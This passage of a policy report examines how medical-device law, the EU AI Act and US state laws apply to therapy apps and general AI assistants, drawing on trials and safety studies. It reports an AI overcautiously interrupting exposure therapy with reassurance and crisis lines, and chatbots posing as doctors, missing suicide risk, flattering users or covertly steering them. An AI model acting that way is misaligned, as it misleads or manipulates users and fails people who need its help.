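Some laws limit particular features. European law, for example, bans AI that infers pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A tutor that complies with this ban may still teach badly or leave pupils worse off when they work without the tutor. A university ethics board approved the Tennessee trial, but such boards review research, not a school's ordinary purchases.

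A school district could run a basic test itself by introducing a tutor in randomly chosen classes first, then giving every class the same exam without AI at the end of term. Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year in Tennessee, so the main expense would probably be staff time. The district would need many classes to detect an effect as small as Khanmigo's, but far fewer to detect a drop as large as the one in Turkey.

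## How intended use decides what medical regulation covers

Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Makers of medical devices may have to satisfy a regulator before selling them and must report certain harms afterwards, whereas a school can buy an AI tutor that no regulator has examined. Two chatbots that give users the same replies can therefore face very different rules.

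### What clinical oversight consists of

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its 2025 briefing for outside advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, describes the protections this regulation can provide.

Companies usually have to produce evidence before they can sell a device. Many people in mental-health trials improve on a placebo, so trials typically give the comparison group a sham app, which resembles the real one but lacks the part meant to treat the illness. This is a tougher test than comparing the app with a waiting list, as the Therabot trial did. The FDA then authorises the device for a defined group of patients. In 2024, for example, it cleared the app Rejoyn for adults aged 22 and over who have major depression and take antidepressants.

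Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report certain injuries and faults to the FDA. Doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The manufacturer may need a new review before it makes a significant change, unless the FDA has already accepted a plan for changes of that kind. Most mental-health devices now authorised require a prescription, so a clinician decides whether the device suits the patient and can step in if the patient gets worse.

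Few devices get all of these protections in full. A high-risk device needs its own proof of safety and effectiveness. For many others, the company only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a route called 510(k). The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale.

At the public meeting summarised in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that the 510(k) pathway was unsuitable for AI therapy and that companies should have to run randomised trials. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said the FDA had cleared some digital devices on limited evidence. He also warned that a company could use FDA authorisation to defend itself against people its chatbot had harmed.

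### What makes software a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. To establish that intention under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA looks for objective intent, meaning the purpose that the company's words and actions show, whatever its managers privately think. The evidence can include the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it.

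Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as "someone to talk to" and never mentions illness on its website. But it gives every new user a depression questionnaire, offers a 12-week course of exercises to those with high scores, and buys ads on searches for depression treatment. The FDA could reasonably conclude that the company intends the chatbot to treat depression.

Under the regulation, evidence of intended use can also include a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. However, if a device is already legally on sale, knowing that health professionals use it for an unapproved purpose is not enough by itself. The FDA could therefore cite a company's knowledge that people use its general assistant to cope with depression, but this might not prove much. A bookseller can know that some customers buy novels to help them through a difficult time without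 intending to treat them.

### From managing stress to treating anxiety

In practice, the FDA does not review most mental-health apps. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if its maker intends it to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to treating or preventing disease. Other low-risk software may still legally be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) sets out which wellness claims fall into each category.

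To qualify under the policy in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product must be low-risk, and its maker must intend it only for general wellness. The table shows how US policy applies to four claims a company might make about its software, assuming the design and the rest of the marketing match the claim.

| What the company offers | Position under US policy |
|---|---|
| Software to "manage stress" | Not a device |
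| A tracker of sleep, work and exercise that "may help living well with anxiety" | The FDA does not enforce device rules |
| A coping "skill of the day" for people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition, for when their anxiety rises | A device, but the FDA does not enforce device rules |
| Software that "helps treat an anxiety disorder" | A device, and the FDA enforces the rules |

The "skill of the day" example falls under a separate FDA policy on low-risk medical software. Under that policy, a product can be intended for people with a diagnosis and still go without FDA review.

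The wording of a claim can decide whether the policy covers a product. A company that mentions a disease in a wellness claim must use the phrase "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with", and experts must generally accept that the healthy habit it promotes helps with that disease. A company that said its sleep tracker treated anxiety would lose the policy's protection, even if the software stayed the same. Promises to boost self-esteem or "enhance learning capacity" also count as wellness claims, so the makers of AI companions and tutors can claim many benefits without review. The FDA says that a product's inclusion in the policy does not show that it is safe or that it works.

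The risk test covers what the product can do as well as what its maker claims. A laser marketed to make people more confident about their appearance fails, because lasers can burn skin and eyes. A product also fails if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses another technology that could endanger people without specific controls. In principle, a chatbot that encourages suicide could fail on that last ground. But all the FDA's examples involve physical risks, such as radiation and electrical stimulation, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the policy does not specifically address AI products.

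Even if the FDA judged a stress chatbot to be dangerous, it might not be able to regulate the chatbot as a device. Congress's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software depends on the software's purpose and has no separate risk test. A chatbot that failed the risk test in the FDA's policy would fall outside that policy, but the agency would still have to show that the chatbot had a medical purpose.

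A chatbot's own replies might provide that evidence. Under the January 2026 revision, a product does not qualify as a wellness product if its "functionality" includes treatment guidance meant to direct medical care. If a stress app tells a user that they have panic disorder and should practise bringing on the symptoms, it is offering a diagnosis and a treatment, even if its maker promised only relaxation. The FDA could argue that this makes the app a medical product. However, the passage comes from a discussion of wearable sensors. It also excludes products that refer to specific diseases, which is hard to reconcile with the permitted claim about living well with anxiety. The FDA has not explained how the passage applies to chatbots, so companies cannot be sure whether their products are covered.

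### The FDA and generative AI

On 6 November 2025 the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI for mental health (docket FDA-2025-N-2338). The meeting was about products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness, and the chair, Ami Bhatt, said it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

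The FDA gave its Digital Health Advisory Committee a hypothetical case in which an adult with major depression refuses therapy but is willing to use a prescribed chatbot at home. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee wanted a clinician to look first for other causes of the symptoms, such as drug use, and to agree on a plan with the patient in case they got worse. Members also suggested a single button to reach help and a warning about overuse. They doubted that waiting lists were a good comparison for trials. They wanted trials to measure patients' functioning as well as their symptoms, and to count how often the chatbot missed someone in danger.

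The FDA then removed the safeguards one at a time. In its first variation, people with a diagnosis could buy the chatbot without a prescription. In the next, the chatbot itself would diagnose depression in people who had not seen a clinician. In the last, it would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. The committee considered this version the riskiest and wanted very strong evidence before anyone sold it. Members thought current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses, judge how severe a depression was or detect suicidal thoughts.

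Like the user in that last version, someone who tells ChatGPT they feel low may have no diagnosis or clinician, and can raise any problem they like. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, so the committee's advice did not apply to it. A company that offered the same conversations as a form of therapy would face the committee's strictest demands.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about the line between wellness and medicine. Thomas Hull, a psychologist speaking about Slingshot AI's consumer app Ash, argued that existing policy dealt with the main risks of wellness chatbots. When a committee member asked how Ash kept wellness separate from medical care, Hull pointed to repeated notices that the app could not diagnose anyone. In her own presentation, Zuckerman responded to this kind of argument by saying that the two categories overlap because a vulnerable person can move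 quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her point is persuasive because a company writes its claims before it knows who will use the app, and someone who downloads it for stress may be suicidal within months.

Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team warned the committee against rigid rules that make every product fit a single diagnosis, since people often have more than one condition. A chatbot authorised only for depression might have to turn away a user who wanted to talk about panic attacks, and the user could then take the problem to an assistant with no authorisation.

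The FDA does not appear to have authorised a generative mental-health product since the meeting. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on an app company's website, reports that the agency's list of AI devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026 and still included no such product. The FDA's minutes confirm that there were none as of November 2025, but not after that. MedTech Dive also reported, after August 2026, that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

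The FDA has not issued guidance either. Moen found that it plans a document on clinical evidence for digital mental-health treatments but has given no date for it. On 18 August 2026, after the committee's meeting, the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI in any area of medicine, so the tracker is wrong that nothing public followed the meeting. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the public submitted hundreds of comments.

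Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the FDA's paper raises the idea of grading risk partly by how independently software acts, on a scale from giving information to acting without supervision. The strictness of a review would then depend more on what the software does. But the FDA's paper is about medical devices, so the scale would apply to a chatbot only if the chatbot counted as one.

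The FDA has shown little interest in regulating general assistants. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said of ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He was talking about tools that only provide information, and added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, whether software is a medical device depends even more directly on what its manufacturer says. The Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose by the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. General-purpose software is not a device under this law, even when it is used in a hospital, and neither is software for lifestyle or wellbeing. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges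 of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a chatbot offering general health information may fall outside device law but must still comply with data-protection and consumer law.

A disclaimer does not cancel a medical claim. In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) examined a health app with an estimated five million downloads. Its opening screen carried a disclaimer that the app was no substitute for professional advice, but the app then offered an "AI Doctor", running on GPT-4, which introduced itself as a cardiologist or another specialist and suggested diagnoses and treatments. Freyer and colleagues concluded that the app was a medical device because it claimed a medical purpose, but it had no approval as one.

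In one test, a user whose sister had died of cancer wrote that they weren't sure they could take it any more. The AI Doctor discussed genetic testing and did not address the possible risk of suicide. In another, it attributed chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight to jet lag, although these can be signs of a blood clot in the lungs. On several dates in 2023 and 2024, the app ranked among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps in Google's store in the largest EU countries. The law's definition was already wide enough to cover the app, so changing the definition would not have solved this problem.

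UK device law also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose. On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS in England, opened a regulatory sandbox called the AI in Mental Health Airlock. In a sandbox, regulators and developers work with real products to find out which tests and safeguards suit those products. The results could show companies that want to sell AI therapy what evidence they will need. But the sandbox does not change the definition of a device, and companies have to apply to join it, which a company that says its chatbot has no medical purpose has little reason to do.

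The MHRA also advises members of the public choosing digital mental-health products to look at what a product claims to do, who it is for and what evidence supports it. This advice is useful to someone comparing therapy apps, but less useful to someone using a general assistant, which may come with no mental-health claims to check.

### Where a medical purpose loosens a rule

A medical purpose usually brings extra duties, but under the EU's AI Act it can also make a practice lawful. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory text, the ban should not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment for a mental illness, if they follow medical standards, for example by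 getting the patient's explicit consent.

This is sensible because therapists deliberately change how people think and behave, and some treatments are distressing. A chatbot that treats a fear of lifts, for example, might press a frightened person to ride in one. Without the recital, a company could worry that an effective treatment looked too much like manipulation.

The recital does not protect everything that a company calls care. In the earlier example, a man asked a chatbot for help with insomnia, and it secretly steered him away from alcohol. The chatbot's maker would struggle to rely on the recital, because the man had not agreed to treatment for his drinking. The maker might not need the recital, though, since the ban applies only where significant harm is at least likely, and the man ended up sleeping better. A company that calls its chatbot a treatment also brings it under device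 law. Calling it a wellness product instead avoids device law but loses the benefit of the recital.

The Act's ban on AI that infers the emotions of pupils and people at work also has a medical exception, but the European Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines. An employer or school cannot rely on this exception to screen people for burnout or depression, even if the aim is to help them. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. An AI tutor that inferred sadness from a pupil's voice would therefore violate the ban, but one that inferred it from typed messages would not.

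These exceptions are the clearest legal example of the report's first premise, that a label of care lowers the barriers institutions put up. Both are limited, because a company needs more than the label. It has to provide treatment that meets medical standards, or use emotion recognition for a genuine medical reason.

### Whether intended use is a good test

Intended use makes some sense as a test because a company controls what it claims about a product, so it can apply the test before launch. The company cannot foresee everything that millions of people will do with a general chatbot. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* quotes Makary as saying that markets and investors want predictability.

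US policy has been less predictable than that suggests. In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP called it a wellness feature, but the FDA considered blood pressure too closely tied to diagnosing disease. Six months later, the agency revised its policy to let wellness products display blood pressure under certain conditions. Foley & Lardner note that the revision took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

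The intended-use test also limits what a medical regulator can control. Dogs, novels and long walks can all relieve low mood, so if an effect on mood were enough to make something a medical device, the FDA would have power over much of ordinary life. Common use would also be a poor test. About a third of UK adults say they have used AI for their mental health, mostly through general assistants, so a company might need to run a depression trial before offering its assistant even for unrelated tasks such as spreadsheets.

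Palmer and Schwan add that strict rules would not stop people from treating themselves with whatever software they can get. They propose voluntary certification for tools sold without a prescription, backed by continuous monitoring and independent audits. Certification would help users identify products with good evidence, but it would do little about a company that makes no claims and chooses not to be audited.

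The main difficulty with intended use is that a company can disclaim a use it knows is common. OpenAI has published its own estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, so it knows that some of its users may be seriously ill. The intended-use test can also discourage research. A company that wants to advertise its chatbot as a treatment for depression needs evidence and authorisation, while a competitor can sell a similar chatbot for stress without running a trial.

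The FDA could address the first problem by relying more heavily on what companies know, as its regulation allows. But if knowledge alone were enough to establish that a product had a medical purpose, companies would have a reason to stay ignorant. Counting suicidal users, or training a model to respond to them better, would create evidence of a medical purpose. Companies would be less likely to be regulated if they never looked, which would leave their users worse off.

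A fairer approach would look for features that make sense only as treatment, such as symptom scores, a planned course of exercises and reminders to attend the next session. The FDA can already consider a product's design, so it could pursue therapy apps disguised as wellness products without a new law. General assistants would be much harder to regulate this way, because they can provide emotional support through ordinary conversation alone.

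## Whether clinical oversight carries over to general chatbots

Medical-device law is difficult to apply to general assistants. That would matter less if these assistants affected people differently from therapy apps, or if people who lost a therapy app went to a clinician instead of ChatGPT. Researchers have some evidence on both points, but much of it comes from the maker of one app.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

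For *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) recruited 185 adults and analysed results for 147. They asked 44 of these to complete nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy that prompts users to say what they want to change and helps them find a small first step. They asked another 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT (mainly running on GPT-4o at the time) as if it were an AI therapist. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires.

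On the PHQ-9 depression scale, ChatMind users improved by 2.7 points more than the untreated group, and ChatGPT users by 2.5 points more. Neither chatbot had a reliable effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. The difference between the chatbots was 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's. The trial could therefore have missed a difference between them about as large as either chatbot's benefit over no treatment.

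Only 92 people completed the final survey. In the ChatGPT group, 62% finished all nine sessions, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group, perhaps partly because ChatMind users had to enter a promotional code. None of the participants was in psychiatric treatment, so the trial can't show how either chatbot would work for patients.

Because the researchers told people to treat ChatGPT as a therapist, both groups used their chatbot for the same purpose. The trial is therefore a useful test of premise 3, that the ability to influence people comes from the model, not the label. The result fits the premise, but it would take a much larger trial to show that the two chatbots are equally effective.

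### Ash against OpenAI's models

Two chatbots could help people equally on average and still differ in how often they do something dangerous. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared three of OpenAI's general models with Ash, the wellness app made by Slingshot AI. Four of its six authors worked for Slingshot.

In one test, researchers asked each model 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question, and GPT-4o judged whether the replies answered directly. The table gives the percentage of direct answers.

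| Clinicians' risk rating | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Low | 27% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| Medium | 18% | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| High | 0% | 34% | 79% | 56% |
| Very high | 0.2% | 0% | 14% | 0.2% |

The paper's abstract cites the overall rates of direct answers in this test, 11% for Ash and 54% for GPT-5, as evidence that Ash produces less "enabling or harmful content". But many of the direct answers were harmless. The very low-risk questions include how many Americans die by suicide each year, and the low-risk ones include how to help a suicidal friend. GPT-5 answered most of these and none of the riskiest questions, while Ash avoided direct answers to nearly all questions, so GPT-5's answers followed the clinicians' ratings more closely. Ash did give fewer direct answers to high-risk questions, where GPT-5.1 did especially badly.

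A second test gives better evidence for Ash. The researchers used 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and counted replies that could enable harm or made it seem normal. The rates were 6% for Ash, 20% for GPT-5, 52% for GPT-5.1 and 43% for GPT-5.2. When the user added that the request was for a presentation, Ash's rate doubled to 12% but was still the lowest. On two further tests, all the models responded safely at least 98.9% of the time.

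The researchers tested OpenAI's models without the instructions the company gives them in ChatGPT, and Ash without the separate software that checks for signs of suicide risk. The results therefore reflect the models more than the finished products.

The paper also audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. A language model flagged 800 of them as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's detection software had caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the others and found a real risk in 80. Ash had given crisis contacts in 77 of those, and the remaining three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

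Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a reassuringly low number, but the psychologists read only conversations that the language model had flagged, so there may have been more. The audit also did not cover false alarms or other dangers, such as encouraging delusions. It did not include a general assistant, so it can't show that Ash is safer than ChatGPT in everyday use.

Nelson, Kalinich and Torous argue in a 2026 *JAMA* viewpoint that whether to choose specialised or general chatbots is the wrong question. The test results support that view. OpenAI's models differed by up to 32 percentage points in how often they gave harmful replies, while GPT-5 and Ash differed by 14. Training for mental health may well make a model safer, but the type of product is not enough to judge its safety, as was also the case in the crisis simulations by Liao and colleagues.

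### Where Ash's users went

In January 2026 Slingshot voluntarily withdrew Ash, its AI wellbeing app, from the UK, citing uncertainty about whether such an app would be treated as a medical device there. General assistants stayed available. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 393 former users in February and March to find out where people go when they lose an app of this kind. Of these, 384 named their main source of support since the withdrawal.

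| Main source of support | Share |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | 27.1% |
| None sought | 26.0% |
| Friends, family or partner | 16.4% |
| Private therapist or counsellor | 8.1% |
| Another mental-health or wellbeing app | 5.5% |
| National Health Service | 4.9% |

Among the 157 people who used general AI for support, 78% gave instant access as a reason and 74% gave cost. Only 18.5% said it felt more helpful than the alternatives. In written comments, some complained that ChatGPT forgot earlier conversations or agreed with them too readily. Others found it about as good as Ash, and a few preferred it because Ash kept asking questions without reaching a conclusion. Eight people mentioned that they kept using Ash through a virtual private network, which can hide a user's location.

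Slingshot's staff ran the survey, and only 5.3% of the 7,415 people they invited responded. The 27.1% who relied mainly on general AI were 104 people. Respondents had typically used Ash for ten sessions, compared with two for those who didn't respond. Staff said in the invitation that the results would inform the company's policy work, so people who wanted Ash back had an extra reason to reply.

The survey also didn't cover where people had found support before the withdrawal. Someone who had already been using ChatGPT alongside Ash would appear to have turned to it afterwards, and a person who no longer needed help, having used Ash to get over a break-up, would appear to have gone without support. Researchers could have separated these cases by asking the same questions before and after January in a country where Ash remained available.

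About 60% of respondents said their access to support had got worse. Slingshot has an interest in treating such answers as evidence of the app's value, and for some people they probably are. Of the 272 people whose comments the researchers analysed, 43 expressed distress at losing Ash, using words such as "devastated". Such distress can also be a sign of dependence, and the survey can't distinguish people who lost something useful from people who had come to need it too much.

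The findings still give reason to doubt that restricting therapy apps will send many people to clinicians. If Ash was safer than the assistants that replaced it, some of its users are now worse off. If ChatGPT works about as well, which is consistent with the small ChatMind trial, they may have lost little beyond Ash's memory and weekly summaries. In either case, a rule that affects only products labelled as therapy does not make general assistants safer.

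### What state therapy laws cover

US states license therapists, and most of the new state laws on AI therapy build on that power. Published lists of these laws differ. In April 2026, MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) listed Idaho, Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) listed six states, with Rhode Island and Vermont in place of Idaho. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) added Colorado and Maine to those six but left out Utah, which allows such chatbots under certain conditions.

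Together, these lists point to eight states with laws aimed at AI therapy: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. Idaho's law seems to belong to a separate group of laws on companion chatbots, which *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes.

The table lists each state's main rule and whether it would probably apply to a general assistant that never calls itself a therapist.

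| State | Main rule | Would it cover such an assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island | Therapy must come from a licensed professional, even when AI is involved | Probably not, unless its ordinary conversations count as therapy |
| Vermont | Mental-health services must come from a mental-health professional | Unclear, because the definitions are broad |
| Nevada | A provider may not present AI as a therapist or offer AI "specifically programmed" to give mental-health care | Probably not |
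| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental-health professional | No |
| Utah | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and protect users' data | Possibly |

These laws can stop plainly misleading claims. Nevada's, for example, could apply to a company that offers a character called "Psychologist". Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health* reports that Colorado also bars chatbots from implying that confidentiality rules such as HIPAA protect what users tell them. People make the same mistake about general assistants, but a ban on false promises won't correct it when users came to believe it without being promised anything.

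In Illinois, much can still depend on what a company claims. The state's law exempts publicly available self-help material that does not purport to offer therapy. Whether a conversation with an assistant counts as self-help material is debatable, but a company has a better case for the exemption if it avoids the word "therapy".

Vermont's law, *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), comes closest to covering ordinary emotional support. Its examples of therapeutic communication include offering "reassurance or empathy in response to emotional or psychological distress". If the person whose sister forgot their birthday lives in Vermont and tells ChatGPT about it, a reply that this must hurt seems to fit that description.

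But the act calls this clinical support, and it defines therapeutic communication as an interaction "intended" to diagnose or treat a mental-health concern, support recovery or give clinical advice. It also defines mental-health services as involving therapeutic decisions, meaning final decisions about diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT was only being kind, but that argument would be weaker if ChatGPT had diagnosed depression and set exercises to treat it. The act doesn't specify whose intention counts, so a court might have to decide whether to look at the company's plans, the user's request or the reply itself.

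Vermont makes exceptions for approved research and for professionals who use AI tools but review and approve the services. A professional can also prescribe or recommend software that the FDA has authorised. The FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative therapy chatbots, so that last exception is of little use for them at present. The state's advisory council on AI must report by 15 January 2027 on professionals' use of the technology.

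Utah's duties are lighter, but its definition of a mental-health chatbot may cover more general chatbots. It includes generative AI that holds therapist-like conversations, if the supplier claims or "a reasonable person would believe" that the AI can provide therapy or help manage a mental-health condition. Many people already use general assistants for this, so a regulator could argue that the belief is reasonable even where the company denies offering therapy. A covered company must tell users that the chatbot is AI before they use it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. It may not sell users' health information or target advertisements based on what they type.

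Moen lists maximum fines per violation of $2,500 in Utah, $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada, and a penalty of $5,000 in Tennessee. AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026* (2026) gives a maximum of $10,000 for Maine. Vermont treats a violation as a breach of its consumer-protection law, which lets the attorney general and private individuals sue. Private lawsuits could matter more than modest fines, because people who have been harmed can sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

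California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, by 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The office of Senator Padilla, the lead sponsor, said the bill would have stopped companies from offering or advertising therapy from a companion chatbot. Even if it had become law, Californians could probably have kept using an assistant that wasn't offered or advertised as therapy.

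Apart from Utah's definition and perhaps Vermont's, these laws support premise 4, that oversight depends on how a product is labeled. Companies may try to keep it that way. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products.

### When reassurance spoils the treatment

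A reply that is sensible in ordinary conversation can be bad therapy, which is a problem for closing this gap by holding general assistants to the same standards as therapy. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the client describes a traumatic memory aloud as if it were happening again. The therapist keeps the client's attention on the memory and asks from time to time how distressed they feel. The aim is for the client to learn that they can bear the memory without escaping from it, and a therapist who calms them too soon may teach them that they can't.

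*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 250 moments from artificially generated therapy sessions of this kind. In one, a client is reliving a car crash in which the car has stopped facing oncoming traffic and the client can't move. A therapist following the treatment would just ask for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 told the client they were safe in the room and should breathe slowly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did much the same and suggested a crisis line. When another client recalled being held hostage, Gemini told them to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

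Three other language models rated how appropriate each reply was as therapy, from 0 to 1. In the 175 moments where the client's state seemed to be getting worse, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.90, Gemini 0.62, Qwen 0.61 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.48. The paper emphasises a steeper fall in scores at the highest level of risk, but it had only six examples at that level and reports two different averages for Sonnet there, 0.72 and 0.33.

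No clinicians rated the replies, and the AI judges often disagreed. GPT-5.4's appropriateness scores averaged 0.90 across the whole test, while Claude Opus 4.6's averaged 0.52. Opus more often identified that the client was in exposure therapy and marked down replies that interrupted it. An AI judge that misses this context may therefore give high scores to reassurance that undermines the treatment.

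Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, in which developers reward models for replies that seem helpful and avoid harm. That is plausible, but they did not test any model without this training. The models' training data may also have contained far more examples of people comforting each other than of exposure therapy. Sonnet did well in most of the scenarios, so safety training does not seem to make a model incapable of this work.

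A second test used cognitive restructuring exercises, in which the model had to challenge a client's unhelpful thought. All four models did well on 146 ordinary exercises. The researchers then took 29 everyday problems, such as housework or sleep, and added a sentence in which the client mentioned thoughts such as wanting to hurt themselves. GPT-OSS-20B left many of these exercises unfinished. Sonnet usually finished them, but the judges flagged safety remarks in 31% of its results, up from 0.7%. Qwen and Gemini responded almost as before.

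The paper counts Sonnet's safety remarks against it, which is debatable. A client who mentions thoughts of self-harm while discussing housework has raised something more urgent, and many therapists would stop to ask about it. The results also don't support the paper's claim that the same models failed in both kinds of therapy. Sonnet was best at exposure therapy but most likely to interrupt the thinking exercises, while Qwen and Gemini showed the reverse pattern.

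The right reply depends on how likely the person is to be in danger. Suppose one in 100 people who describe an assault to a general assistant in the present tense is being attacked at that moment. Giving all of them an emergency number would needlessly interrupt 99 people to help one, which most people would accept. In an exposure session that a therapist has arranged, the figure might be one in 10,000, and the interruptions would spoil the treatment for nearly everyone. A general assistant can ask whether the person is safe when the situation is unclear, but it shouldn't assume that a frightened user is doing a therapy exercise.

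The rules for delivering a particular treatment therefore suit products that offer it, but would be dangerous as a general standard for ChatGPT. A company also can't design one trial to prove that an assistant treats whatever its users bring up. Other parts of clinical oversight could carry over more easily. For example, a company can investigate and report serious injuries without first deciding whether its product is therapy.

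## Rules triggered by what a system does

Since January 2026, California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has regulated some chatbots based on the relationship they can have with a person, whatever their makers call them. It is an important exception to premise 4, that oversight depends on the label. Other states have since passed similar laws.

### California's definition of a companion

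Under SB 243, a companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir people's emotions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that, unless an exclusion applies, a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether it counts as a companion.

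The duties fall on the operator, who is whoever makes the chatbot available. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to a crisis service if they mention either. It must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. When it knows a user is a minor, it must always give this notice, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps against sexual content. From July 2027 it must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services.

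A companion app such as Replika clearly meets the definition. Its maker needs a crisis protocol but may not have to tell adults that they are talking to software, since few people who download an app advertised as an AI companion would think they were talking to a person.

A general-purpose assistant with memory probably meets the definition too. It can comfort someone whose sister forgot their birthday, then ask about the sister a week later. OpenAI could call ChatGPT a productivity tool, but the exclusion applies only if people use the bot solely for such purposes, and many people use ChatGPT for emotional support. The case is weaker for an assistant without memory, because every conversation starts from scratch. But the definition introduces sustaining a relationship with the words "including by," so a court could treat it as an example rather than a requirement.

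SB 243 has no exemption for schools. It doesn't cover a traditional cognitive tutor, because that kind of tutor cannot hold a conversation. It could cover a language-model tutor that remembers a pupil and consoles them about their parents' separation, even if the school bought it to teach algebra. If the tutor responds to messages about the separation only by suggesting that the pupil talk to a teacher, its maker has a good argument that it cannot meet social needs and so is not covered.

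California's SB 243 doesn't cover a shop's help bot while customers use it only for customer service. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that its definition might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. That worry is reasonable for a shop that puts a language model on its website with few restrictions, because customers can talk to it about anything. The shop can largely avoid the problem by limiting the bot to orders and refunds.

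These companies can change their legal position by changing what their chatbots remember or discuss, but not by rewriting their advertisements alone. SB 243's weakness is that it applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship but mostly regulates how they handle suicide. A company could comply fully while its chatbot flattered an adult each night and begged them not to leave.

### Adam's Law

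California's next law deals with the relationship between user and chatbot, but only for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the text of Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and most of its duties start in July 2027.

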